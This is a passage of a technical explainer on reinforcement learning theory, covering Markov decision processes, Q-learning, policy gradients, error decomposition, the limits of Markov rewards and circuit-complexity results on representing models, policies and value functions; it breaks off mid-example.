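# Representational capacity, optimisation and generalisation as open problems in reinforcement learning

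## How a reinforcement learning agent is defined and trained

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trying actions and receiving a numerical score, the reward, for what happens. The program is called the agent, and everything it acts on is the environment. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, name trial-and-error search and delayed reward as the two most important distinguishing features of this kind of learning. Reward can be delayed because an action's effects may come much later, as when a chess move decides a game that ends forty moves afterwards. The field has roots in the psychology of animal learning and the mathematics of optimal control. Its agents have learned to play backgammon, Atari video games and Go at or above the level of strong human players.

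A reinforcement learning agent can perform badly for three reasons. Its model may be unable to represent a good way of acting, training may fail to find one that the model can represent, or what the agent learned may not carry over to new situations. Most of the vocabulary needed to describe these problems precisely comes from a mathematical object called the Markov decision process.

### The Markov decision process

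A Markov decision process describes a task as a sequence of steps. At each step, the environment is in some state $s$ and the agent picks an action $a$. The environment then returns a reward $r$, which is a single number, and moves to a next state $s'$, a change called a transition. The transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ and the expected rewards $R(s, a)$ describe how the environment works.

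"Markov" means that these quantities depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a restriction on the state, which must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. Real agents often observe less than that. For example, a camera on a robot in a maze shows the wall ahead but not the robot's position. Murphy (2024), in the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, describes two common remedies: treating the last few observations together as the state, or giving the agent a memory.

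Murphy's smallest example is a corridor of five cells. The three middle cells are numbered 1, 2 and 3 from left to right. The agent can step left or right, and the run ends when it reaches either end cell. Its only reward is 1, for entering the right-hand end cell.

One run from start to stop is an episode. Where the designer fixes the number of steps in advance, that number is the horizon, $H$. The return is the sum of the rewards from some step onwards, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

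$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives on the third step counts for 0.81. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task never ends, and it makes earlier rewards worth more than later ones of the same size. In the corridor, an agent in cell 2 with $\gamma = 1$ has no reason to prefer right to left, since it can go left, turn round and still collect the full reward. With $\gamma = 0$ it has no reason either, because neither step brings an immediate reward. A value between 0 and 1 gives the preference for faster routes that a designer usually wants, although $\gamma = 1$ is a common and harmless choice when the horizon is fixed.

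A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule the agent uses to choose actions based on what it observes. It may assign one action to each state or give probabilities $\pi(a \mid s)$. The aim of training is to find a policy with the highest possible expected return.

### Values and the Bellman equation

The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return for an agent that starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s, a)$ is the expected return for an agent that starts in $s$, takes action $a$ regardless of $\pi$, and then follows $\pi$. With a fixed horizon of $H$ steps, both also depend on how many steps are left. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines $V_h^\pi(s)$ as the expected total reward from step $h$ to step $H$, and sets all values after the last step to zero.

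An optimal policy is one that no other policy outperforms from any state. Its value functions are written $V^*$ and $Q^*$. An agent can act optimally with $Q^*$ alone by taking the action with the highest value in each state, which researchers call acting greedily. $V^*$ is less convenient because comparing two actions with it requires knowing where each one leads.

The optimal Q-function satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

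$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s,a)}\Big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\Big]$$

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. This relation between consecutive steps replaces a sum over all future rewards.

In the corridor with $\gamma = 0.9$, stepping right from cell 3 is worth 1. Stepping right from cell 2 gives no immediate reward but leads to cell 3, where the best action is worth 1, so it is worth 0.9. By the same reasoning, stepping right from cell 1 is worth 0.81. Stepping left from cell 2 leads to cell 1, so it is worth 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73. The greedy agent in cell 2 therefore steps right, because 0.9 is greater than 0.73.

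If the transition probabilities and rewards are known and the states are few, a computer can solve the equation by brute repetition. It starts with any guess, replaces every entry with the right-hand side of the equation, and does so again and again. Each sweep shrinks the largest error by at least the factor $\gamma$. (This guarantee holds for tables and can fail once a neural network takes the table's place.)

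Usually the agent doesn't know the probabilities and can learn only from the transitions it has experienced. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins developed in 1989, handles this case. After each transition, it moves the entry $Q(s,a)$ towards the target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$. In Murphy's run of the algorithm on the corridor, every entry starts at zero and each update sets the entry equal to its target. The first episode that reaches the goal changes only the entry for moving right from cell 3, which becomes 1. The second episode raises the entry for moving right from cell 2 to 0.9, and the third raises the one for cell 1 to 0.81, so the reward's effect spreads back one cell per episode. Using the learner's own current estimate for the next state in the target is called bootstrapping, and it is the source of much of the trouble with learned values.

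### What the agent learns, and why a table is not enough

The agent in the corridor learned a Q-function. It could instead have estimated the transition probabilities and rewards, which together form an environment model, and then planned with them. Or it could have adjusted its policy directly, without learning values. *An Incomplete Theory for RL*, a blog post on open problems in the theory, points out that a model determines an optimal Q-function and a Q-function determines a policy, so a learner that can represent the right model can derive the other two from it. Assuming that a learner can represent a good policy is therefore weaker than assuming that it can represent an optimal Q-function or the right model. Many agents combine these approaches. Actor-critic methods train a policy and use a learned value function to judge its actions.

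Whichever it learns, a table with one entry per state soon becomes hopeless. Backgammon has about $10^{20}$ states, and Sutton and Barto reckoned in 2018 that solving its Bellman equation would take the fastest computers thousands of years. Data runs out as well as computing time. Long and Han (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, give the number of samples that a table-based learner needs to come within $\epsilon$ of the best return as roughly

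$$\frac{H^3\,|\mathcal{S}|\,|\mathcal{A}|}{\epsilon^2}$$

where $|\mathcal{S}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ count the states and actions. The cost grows in proportion to the number of states, and for a robot whose joint angles vary continuously that number is infinite. The underlying problem is that an entry in a table carries no information about its neighbours, so the agent has to visit everything.

Function approximation replaces the table with a parametrised function, now nearly always a neural network. Adjusting the parameters to fit one state also changes the output for other states. This allows the agent to act sensibly in a backgammon position it has never seen, but it also means that fitting one state can make the output for another less accurate. The approximation need not be good everywhere. Sutton and Barto remark that TD-Gammon, the backgammon program Gerry Tesauro built in the early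 1990s, may choose badly in a large fraction of all positions and still play superbly, because those positions rarely arise in games against experts.

### Fitted Q-iteration

Fitted Q-iteration is the Bellman equation turned into a series of regression problems. Long and Han give a version for a fixed horizon and no discount, with a simulator that accepts any state and action. It works backwards from the end of the episode:

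1. Set the Q-function after the last step, $Q_{H+1}$, to zero everywhere.
2. For the current step $h$, beginning with $h = H$, choose a batch of state–action pairs and run each through the simulator to get a reward $r$ and a next state $s'$.
3. Compute a target for each pair: $y = r + \max_{a'} Q_{h+1}(s', a')$.
4. Among the functions the learner can represent, find the one with the smallest average squared distance from the targets. That function is $Q_h$.
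5. Go back one step and repeat until $h = 1$. The finished policy acts greedily on the fitted functions.

In the corridor with $H = 3$, only one state-action pair has a target of 1 at the last step: moving right from cell 3. One step earlier, moving right from cell 2 also has a target of 1, because it leads to a cell whose value is now 1. One step before that, moving right from cell 1 has a target of 1 as well.

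Squared error suits this fit because the function that minimises it is the average of the targets, and the Bellman equation requires an average over next states. The method has two weaknesses. The targets for step $h$ inherit any errors in the fit at step $h+1$. And, as Long and Han note, the sampled pairs should be representative of those an agent would meet under the optimal policy, which is not yet known. The deep Q-network (DQN), the 2015 system that made this family of methods famous on Atari games, applies the same idea with a neural network, but takes only a few small fitting steps before it recomputes its targets.

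### The policy gradient

Policy gradient methods skip the Bellman equation and change the policy directly. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is a function with adjustable parameters $\theta$, typically a network that outputs a probability for each action. Let $J(\theta)$ be its expected return. The method needs the gradient of $J$, the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises the return fastest. For a fixed horizon without discounting it is:

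$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_h \mid s_h)\; G_h\right], \qquad G_h = \sum_{k=h}^{H} r_k$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_h \mid s_h)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes action $a_h$ more probable in state $s_h$. The return $G_h$, the reward collected from step $h$ onward, scales the update in that direction and reverses it when negative. $G_h$ excludes earlier rewards because the action cannot affect them. The expectation $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}$ is an average over episodes that the current policy produces.

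The probability of an episode is a product of policy terms and transition terms, so its logarithm is a sum of their logarithms. The transition terms do not contain $\theta$, so their gradient is zero and they drop out of the formula. The agent can therefore learn to increase its return without a model of its environment.

In practice, the agent repeatedly runs a batch of episodes with its current policy, averages the bracketed quantity over them, moves $\theta$ a small step in the resulting direction, and discards the episodes. Suppose the corridor agent has one parameter, which sets the probability of stepping right in every cell, and that this probability is currently one half. Each step then contributes the return that followed it, multiplied by +0.5 if the step was to the right and −0.5 if it was to the left. An episode that goes right twice from cell 2 earns a return of 1 and contributes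 +1. An episode that goes left twice earns a return of 0 and contributes 0, so when reward is rare, most episodes contribute nothing to the update.

An episode that goes left once and then right three times also contributes +1, but the useless first step gets full credit for the reward merely because the reward came later. These errors average out over enough episodes, but with few episodes the estimate is noisy. The usual way to reduce the noise is to subtract a baseline from $G_h$, typically the estimated value of the state, so that each action gets credit only for doing better than expected. This does not change the average of the estimate.

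The two procedures also differ in the data they can use. The policy gradient is on-policy, meaning that it averages over episodes from the current policy. Each update changes the policy, so earlier episodes can't be reused unless they are reweighted to correct for the change. Q-learning is off-policy. Its target takes the maximum over next actions, regardless of what the agent did next, so it can train on any transition, including those from older versions of the agent, log files and human demonstrations. DQN therefore stores past transitions in a buffer and trains on each of them many times.

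### How this differs from supervised learning

In supervised learning, which is used to train image classifiers, for example, someone supplies examples labelled with the correct answers. Reinforcement learning differs in two ways, and both affect what can go wrong later.

A reinforcement learning agent receives a reward for the action it took but is not shown which action was best. By contrast, a classifier that labels a cat as a dog during training is given the correct label. An agent that receives a reward of 0.3 can find out whether another action would have brought 0.9 only by trying it.

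The agent's behaviour also determines which data it learns from. A classifier's training set stays the same however badly the classifier performs, whereas an agent that never turns left collects no data about what lies to the left. Sutton and Barto demonstrate the problem with a very simple task that has one state and ten actions, each giving a reward that varies randomly around its own fixed average. They generated 2,000 such tasks and let each learner make 1,000 choices on each. A learner that always took the action with the best record so far settled at a reward of about 1 per choice, where 1.55 was possible. It found the best action in only about a third of the tasks. In the rest, its first samples of that action had given poor rewards and it never tried the action again. A learner that picked at random one time in ten usually found the best action and did better in the long run, though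 its random picks kept it from choosing that action more than 91% of the time. Trying actions to learn what they lead to is called exploration, and supervised learning in its pure form has no counterpart to it.

### Where the method is in use

Long and Han list video games, Go and robotics among the applications that pushed the field towards function approximation. Murphy gives the further examples of choosing which advertisement to show on a web page and which treatment to give a patient in a clinical trial, both close to the single-state task above.

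The survey's December 2025 version also has a chapter on language models. Here the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and an action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The transition appends the token to the text. The policy is the language model itself, which already assigns a probability to every possible next token before reinforcement learning begins. The reward may come from a second model trained on human judgements. It may also be a verifiable reward, which a program computes by, for example, running unit tests on code or comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one. Murphy lists several algorithms for this kind of training, including PPO and GRPO, and most derive from the policy gradient. In the simplest version, the check returns 1 or 0 when the text is complete, so a solution thousands of tokens long gets a single number that doesn't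 show which tokens contributed to it.

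## Three sources of failure: representation, optimisation and generalisation

The three-way division of failures borrows a piece of arithmetic from supervised learning. A supervised learner tries to match a target function $f^*$, the best predictor there could be. It has $n$ training examples and a class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions to choose from, for instance all those that a given neural network can compute. Training ends with some function $\hat f$ in that class. Let $L(f)$ be the average loss of $f$, meaning its penalty for wrong predictions, over all the data that could turn up and not just the training examples. The amount by which $\hat f$ falls short is then a sum of three terms:

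$$L(\hat f)-L(f^*)=\underbrace{L(f_{\mathcal F})-L(f^*)}_{\text{approximation error}}+\underbrace{L(f_n)-L(f_{\mathcal F})}_{\text{estimation error}}+\underbrace{L(\hat f)-L(f_n)}_{\text{optimisation error}}$$

Here $f_{\mathcal F}$ is the function in the class with the lowest loss over all possible data, and $f_n$ is the one with the lowest loss on the $n$ training examples. Approximation error arises when the target lies outside the class, so it would remain even with unlimited data and perfect training. Estimation error comes from choosing a function using only $n$ examples. Optimisation error arises when training does not reach $f_n$.

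Learning theorists had long worked with the approximation and estimation terms, and Bottou and Bousquet (2008) added the optimisation term in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*. They reasoned that with very large data sets, the limit on learning is computing time rather than the number of examples. The training loss is only a proxy for $L$, so there is little point in minimising it very precisely.

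### A worked example

Suppose the target is $f^*(x)=x^2$, with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and squared error as the loss. The learner can represent only straight lines through the origin, $f(x)=wx$. A line with slope $w$ has the loss

$$L(w)=0.0125+\tfrac{1}{3}(w-0.75)^2$$

so the best slope is 0.75, and the approximation error is 0.0125. Now give the learner a single training example, the input 0.6 with the output 0.36. The line that fits it exactly has slope 0.6 and a loss of 0.0200, which makes the estimation error 0.0075. Finally, let training start from a slope of 0 and stop too soon, at 0.45. The loss there is 0.0425, so the optimisation error is 0.0225.

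Longer training would remove the optimisation error of 0.0225, and more examples would remove the generalisation error of 0.0075, but only a richer class of functions that includes curves can remove the representation error of 0.0125.

The optimisation error can also be negative. If training had started from a slope of 1 and stopped early at 0.75, it would have reached the best line by luck. The optimisation error would then be −0.0075, which exactly cancels the estimation error.

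Long and Han write the decomposition in terms of distances between functions, which gives an inequality:

$$\|f^*-\hat f\|\;\le\;\|f^*-f_{\mathcal F}\|+\|f_{\mathcal F}-f_n\|+\|f_n-\hat f\|$$

The distance is the root-mean-square difference over the input distribution, and the inequality holds because a path through two intermediate points can't be shorter than the direct one. In the example, where training stopped at 0.45, the three distances are about 0.11, 0.09 and 0.09. They add up to 0.29, while the actual distance is 0.21. No term can be negative in this version, but the sum is only an upper limit on the actual distance.

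Enlarging the class lowers the approximation error but tends to raise the estimation error and the computing time. Bottou and Bousquet analysed such trade-offs for linear models with convex losses and found that stochastic methods did best on new data despite being the worst at optimisation. Stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters after each randomly chosen example, needs a number of steps proportional to $1/\rho$ to bring the training loss within $\rho$ of its minimum, whereas ordinary gradient descent needs only about $\log(1/\rho)$. But each stochastic step uses only one example instead of the whole training set, so the method gets through far more data in the same time. *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap*, a post on learning theory, argues that the three errors are difficult to disentangle in practice.

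### Jang's ratings of 2017

*Expressivity, Trainability, and Generalization in Machine Learning* (2017), by the machine learning researcher Eric Jang, describes a similar division in everyday terms. Jang credits the scheme to Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a colleague at Google Brain, and uses it to ask which of the three each new research paper improves. Expressivity, another name for representational capacity, concerns what computations a model can perform. Trainability concerns how easily training fits the model to data. Generalisation concerns how the model performs on data it was not trained on, and Jang splits it in two.

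Weak generalisation is performance on data that differ slightly from the training distribution. A robot's camera picks up noise, the light changes, and parts wear down, so even data nominally from the same source vary a little. Strong generalisation is performance after a large shift in the distribution, when the data look quite different but still come from the same underlying world. Jang's favourite example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned entirely by playing against itself. When it played humans, it faced a kind of opponent absent from its training, who was also trying to steer the game into unfamiliar positions.

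In November 2017, Jang rated the state of machine learning as follows:

| | Expressivity | Trainability | Weak generalisation | Strong generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Easy | OK | Getting there | Hard |
| Unsupervised learning | Easy | OK | Getting there | Hard |
| Reinforcement learning | Easy | Hard | Mega-hard | Mega-hard |

The argument for rating expressivity "easy" was that networks with only four layers could already solve Atari games and simulated robot control tasks, and that adding layers provides more capacity if needed. But Jang was less certain than the table suggests. He called expressivity the most mysterious of the three because nobody has a good way to measure how much of it a task requires.

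Jang rated trainability "hard" partly from experience. When Jang added one dimension to a robot control task, the agent's performance fell from above 80% to 10%. The same algorithm could also give different results when only the random seed changed. Jang also complained that the field had hardly looked at generalisation. Most benchmarks were fixed environments in which an agent could do well by finding a good policy for that environment alone.

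These ratings are one researcher's opinion, not based on measurement, and they date from before anyone trained large language models with reinforcement learning. They are useful because they are specific enough to be proved wrong. The "easy" rating is the boldest, since it rests on benchmarks that small networks happened to solve.

### The three errors in reinforcement learning

Long and Han carry approximation, estimation and optimisation error over to reinforcement learning, and each changes its meaning on the way.

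A value-based agent needs to approximate the optimal Q-function, which depends on the environment's transition probabilities and rewards. Whether the chosen function class can approximate it therefore depends on the environment. Whether the class is sufficient also depends on the algorithm, because some algorithms need it to contain functions that arise only at intermediate steps of the computation.

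Long and Han replace estimation error with sample complexity, the number of samples an agent needs to obtain a near-optimal policy. In supervised learning, the gap between the loss on training examples and the loss on fresh ones indicates the estimation error. That gap is not enough in reinforcement learning, because the agent's finished policy may visit states that were rare in its training data (the distribution mismatch).

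Optimisation error depends on the method. The analysis of supervised regression largely applies to fitted Q-iteration. Policy gradient methods are harder to analyse because their data change with every update, and their convergence rate is a central topic in the theory.

An agent also pays for its errors differently, because it acts on its estimates many times in a row. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, give a bound that makes the effect visible. It concerns fitted Q-iteration with a discount factor $\gamma$, run for $J$ rounds with fresh data in each:

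$$\text{average loss of value}\;\le\;\frac{2\gamma\,C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\max_j \varepsilon_j}\;+\;\frac{4\gamma^{J+1}R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The quantity $\varepsilon_j$ is the sum of the expected approximation, estimation and optimisation errors in round $j$, with the estimation error counted twice. $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, and the term containing it shrinks towards zero with more rounds. The factor $C$ measures how well the training data cover the states and actions that policies can reach, and it equals 1 when coverage is perfect and is larger otherwise.

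Suppose that coverage is perfect, that no reward exceeds 1, and that $\sqrt{\varepsilon_j}$ is 0.01 in every round, which is a very good fit. With $\gamma=0.9$, the factor in front of the square root is 180, and the bound allows a loss of 1.8 out of a maximum return of 10. With $\gamma=0.99$, the factor is 19,800, and the bound guarantees nothing because it allows a loss of 198, more than the maximum return of 100. This is a worst-case limit, and a real agent may do much better, but the three errors that add up harmlessly in supervised learning can grow by a factor of thousands in reinforcement learning.

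### Estimation error and new environments

People often use "generalisation" to mean either coping with too few samples or coping with a changed environment. The decomposition covers only the first, because all its terms refer to a single distribution of data.

The straight-line learner shows the difference. With unlimited examples between 0 and 1 and a perfect optimiser, it finds the slope 0.75, and its estimation and optimisation errors are zero. On inputs between 1 and 2, however, its average squared error is 1.89, about 150 times its error of 0.0125 on inputs between 0 and 1. The limited class explains only a little of this, since a line with slope 1.61 would have an error of 0.17 on the new inputs, but the training data gave the learner no reason to choose that line.

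The same can happen to an agent in the five-cell corridor. After enough episodes, its table of values is exact. If someone then moves the reward to the left-hand end, the agent still walks right, and no number of further episodes in the old corridor would change that. Collecting more samples fixes estimation error, but this kind of failure requires different samples or a learner whose assumptions happen to suit the new environment.

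Jang's weak generalisation resembles estimation error with small disturbances added. Strong generalisation has no counterpart in the decomposition, so an agent with a tiny estimation error may still be rated "mega-hard" in Jang's last column.

### A different list: generalisation, exploration and error amplification

Reinforcement learning theorists sometimes divide the subject differently. In *An Incomplete Theory for RL*, Gene Li names generalisation, exploration and error amplification as the fundamental challenges when the state space is large.

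Li uses "generalisation" to mean drawing conclusions about unseen states of the same environment, not performance in a new one. The learner begins with a class of candidate functions that encodes a prior belief about what a good answer looks like. In the guarantees Li has in mind, the number of samples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so a class of a million candidate Q-functions contributes a factor of about 14, however many states there are.

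Exploration is hard to the extent that different policies lead to different places. One measure of this is the coverability coefficient:

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}=\min_{\mu}\;\max_{\pi,\,h,\,s}\;\frac{d^{\pi}_h(s)}{\mu_h(s)}$$

Here $d^\pi_h(s)$ is the probability that an agent following policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ at step $h$, and $\mu$ is a single distribution over states for each step, chosen to cover all the policies as well as possible. If every policy passes through the same few states, the coefficient is small. In a tree where the agent goes left or right 20 times and the branches never rejoin, the last layer has $2^{20}$ states, a little over a million, and some policy reaches each of them with certainty. No single distribution can give them all much weight, so the coefficient is also $2^{20}$.

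Error amplification is the growth of mistakes over a long horizon, as in the bound for fitted Q-iteration, and Li suspects that it is the greatest of the three challenges. Li's illustration is the same kind of tree with a reward hidden at the end of one branch. A policy here is just a list of 20 left-or-right choices. The logarithm of the number of such lists is about 14, so by the standards of supervised learning the class is small. The agent may nevertheless have to try something like a million lists before it finds the reward. (The example would serve just as well for exploration, which suggests that Li's headings overlap too.)

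Li's list omits optimisation. The theory covers how many samples a learner needs, but mostly leaves out the computation time needed to use them. Representation appears on the list only as an assumption. Li considers it reasonable to assume that today's huge networks can come close to representing the right function, which agrees with Jang's description of representation as "easy", but objects that many proofs need much stronger assumptions about the function class.

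Jang's list does not include exploration. Jang discusses rare rewards, which leave most attempts uninformative, as a problem of trainability. Jang can therefore classify an agent's failure at a task as an optimisation failure when the other author would call it an exploration failure.

### What the decomposition takes for granted

The arithmetic starts from a training set already drawn from a fixed distribution, but a reinforcement learning agent's data depend on what it does. Long and Han distinguish two situations. If the agent has a simulator that accepts any state and action, it can sample whichever ones it chooses. If it can only play episodes from the start, it must reach a state before it can learn anything there, and it must weigh actions that look good against actions it knows little about. A common method adds a bonus to each action's estimated value, larger where the estimate is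 more uncertain, and picks the action with the highest total.

Poor exploration doesn't fit well under any of the three headings. The greedy learner described earlier tried the best of ten actions, got unlucky rewards and never went back to it. Its table could represent the right answer, it averaged its data correctly, and its environment never changed. The nearest label is estimation error. More data usually reduces estimation error, but another thousand choices by the same rule would bring no new data about the neglected action.

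The decomposition also takes the goal as given. All the errors measure a shortfall against a reward function, so an agent could have none of them and still not do what its designer wanted. Sometimes the designer has simply written down the wrong reward. But there are also tasks for which no right one exists. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved this for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. ("Expressivity" here refers to the reward function and has nothing to do with the capacity of the agent's network.)

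Abel and colleagues considered three ways in which a designer might specify a task: as a set of acceptable policies, as a ranking of policies, or as a ranking of the paths an agent might take. For each, they showed that some combinations of task and environment have no Markov reward that captures the task. In one of their examples, a robot moves on a square grid with an obstacle in the middle, and the designer wants it to go all the way round, either clockwise or anticlockwise. A reward captures this task if the two acceptable policies do equally well and every other policy does worse.

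No such reward exists because, if both policies were optimal, the clockwise and anticlockwise steps would both be optimal actions in every cell of the loop. An agent that steps clockwise in one cell and anticlockwise in the next would then also get the highest possible return, even though it only moves back and forth between two cells. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) turns this reasoning into an exact condition. A set of policies is the full set of optimal policies for some Markov reward only if it consists of all the policies that keep to a separate list of permitted actions for each state. For the same reason, no Markov reward makes it uniquely optimal to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability.

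The problem in the grid example disappears if the state also records the robot's current direction, since a reward can then favour continuing that way. The theorem is therefore partly a warning about states that leave out relevant history. Experiments by Abel and colleagues suggest that tasks without a suitable reward are not rare. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and under nearly all the conditions they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also gave an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a finite environment or reports that there is none.

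Another of their theorems shows that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments, yet no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will end up in may therefore be unable to write the reward, even if the task is expressible in each candidate environment.

All of this assumes the reward hypothesis, the idea that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) argues that the field relies on it too readily. The paper draws on a 2023 analysis by Michael Bowling and colleagues, who worked out which preferences a Markov reward can capture. These preferences must satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility theory and a fifth about how they treat time.

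The three authors doubt that two of the axioms should apply to every goal. Completeness requires a definite comparison between any two outcomes, but some philosophers hold that values such as happiness and justice have no common measure. Independence requires that a preference between two prospects stay the same when both are mixed with the same third prospect. Many people violate it when one option offers certainty, a pattern called the Allais paradox, and a designer who cares about risk in that way can't express the goal as a reward. The authors don't propose giving up rewards, but they ask designers to know which goals a reward rules out and to stay open to other ways of stating a goal, such as constraints or logical formulas.

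## What an agent has to represent: a model, a policy or a value function

*Expressivity, Trainability, and Generalization in Machine Learning* rates capacity as "easy" because it grows quickly with depth. Most networks consist of rectified linear units, which output the weighted sum of their inputs when it is positive and zero otherwise, so the network computes a function made of straight pieces. With one input and one hidden layer of 100 units, the function can have at most 101 pieces. With three such layers, the limit is 101³, or about a million.

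In 2017 it also looked as if standard tasks needed hardly any capacity. Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, trained six simulated robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo with policies that had no trained hidden layer at all. Their linear policy multiplies the robot's observations, such as joint positions and velocities, by a matrix of weights and adds a constant to get the motor torques. Their RBF policy first passes the observations through a fixed set of random sine waves and then does the same. They compared the scores with published results for neural networks:

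| Robot | Linear policy | RBF policy | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 366 | 365 | 131 |
| Hopper | 3,651 | 3,810 | 3,668 |
| Cheetah | 4,149 | 6,620 | 4,800 |
| Walker | 5,234 | 5,867 | 5,594 |
| Ant | 4,607 | 4,816 | 5,007 |
| Humanoid | 6,440 | 6,849 | 6,482 |

A linear policy, which is a single matrix, was enough to make a simulated humanoid run. But the benchmarks started each robot in nearly the same posture every time, and the policies worked only close to the movements they had practised. A small push made the walker fall over, and it could not get up. When Rajeswaran and colleagues sometimes started the walker lying on the ground, the policy's capacity began to affect performance. An RBF policy with 500 sine waves scored highest, followed by a neural network. The linear policy got up and moved forward, but with a less efficient gait.

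These scores show that good policies for the benchmarks can be simple, but they give little evidence about how complicated the value functions are for the same robots. Deriving a Q-function from a model, or a policy from a Q-function, takes computation, and a network that represents the result has to contain that computation in some form.

### A puzzle with four bits

*On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) describes a small environment with simple rules but a complex value function. Each state is a string of bits, four in this example. Each action flips the bits at two chosen positions, or changes nothing if the two positions are the same. The agent receives a reward of 1 for every step it begins in state 0000. An episode has as many steps as there are bits.

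From 0110, the agent can flip the second and third bits and reach 0000. It then stays there and collects a reward on each of the three remaining steps. From 0111 it can never get there. Flipping two bits changes the number of ones by two or not at all, so an odd number of ones stays odd. The values at the start of an episode are therefore:

| Number of ones | Number of states | Value |
|---|---|---|
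| 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 8 | 0 |

To tell whether a state has any value, one must know its parity, that is, whether it has an even or odd number of ones.

Zhu and colleagues measure complexity with circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, where AND and OR gates may take any number of inputs. The class AC⁰ contains the functions that such circuits can compute when the number of layers stays fixed and the number of gates grows only polynomially with the length of the input. The reward is in AC⁰ because one AND gate can check that every bit is zero. The transitions are also in AC⁰ because each new bit depends only on the old bit and on whether the action specifies its position.

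Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in 1984 that parity is not in AC⁰. A two-layer circuit can compute the parity of four bits with eight AND gates, one for each odd pattern, and an OR gate that joins them. The same design for 40 bits needs $2^{39}$ AND gates, about 550 billion. More layers help, but no fixed number of layers makes the number of gates polynomial. The values can't be in AC⁰ either. If an AC⁰ circuit computed the value in binary, one extra OR gate over its output digits would show whether the value was above zero, and that would give the parity.

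Zhu and colleagues do not discuss the policy, but the optimal policy in this environment is simply to flip the first two ones and, at 0000, to name the same position twice. In states with an odd number of ones, every action is equally useless, so choosing an action does not require detecting them. A circuit in AC⁰ can find the first two ones. An agent can therefore act optimally here without being able to tell whether its position is hopeless.

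How much should this worry someone who uses neural networks? On its own, not much. A neuron adds up its inputs, which is exactly what AND and OR gates are bad at. Let $c$ be the number of ones, and let $[x]_+$ be $x$ when it is positive and zero otherwise. Then the value is

$$V^*(c)=4-4[c]_+ +7[c-1]_+-6[c-2]_+ +5[c-3]_+$$

Each bracket is one rectified linear unit, so a network with four hidden units represents the value function exactly, and $n$ units are enough for $n$ bits. The main theorem of Zhu and colleagues covers a broader family of environments but has the same weakness, because the values there depend on how many bits differ from a target string and can again be found by counting.

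### Satisfiable formulas and circuits with unknown outputs

Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, raised this objection to the earlier result and looked for a wider gap. Their argument uses some larger classes of problems:

- TC⁰ is AC⁰ with an additional gate that outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. Such circuits can count. Neural networks with a fixed number of layers, polynomial width and limited numerical precision can compute nothing outside TC⁰.
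- P contains the yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps polynomial in the length of the input.
- NP contains those for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly, even if finding one may take far longer.

A problem is complete for P or NP if it is in the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it with little computation, which makes it among the hardest in the class. Most computer scientists believe that TC⁰ is smaller than P and that P is smaller than NP, but nobody has proved either. The results for neural networks depend on these conjectures.

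In the 3-SAT environment, the state contains a logical formula, a true-or-false setting for each variable and a step counter. The formula is made of clauses such as "$u_1$ or not $u_2$ or $u_3$", all of which must hold. At the first step the agent may give up, which earns 0.5 at the end of the episode. Otherwise it sets the variables one at a time and earns 1 if the finished setting satisfies the formula and 0 if not. The model is in AC⁰, because a transition only writes one bit and advances the counter, and checking a finished setting takes a few layers of gates. But the right first action depends on whether any satisfying setting exists, and deciding that is NP-complete. Computing the optimal value at the first step is equally hard, since it is 1 if the formula can be satisfied and 0.5 if it can't.

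The circuit-value environment separates the policy from the value. The state contains a logic circuit and a list of its gates' outputs, all unknown at first. An action picks a gate, and if the gate's inputs are known, the environment fills in its output. The agent receives a reward if the final gate outputs 1. For example, a circuit might have four gates: gate 1 is the constant 1, gate 2 is the constant 0, gate 3 is "1 or 2", and gate 4, the final one, is "not 3". The agent evaluates the gates in order and gets 1, 0, 1 and 0, so it receives no reward.

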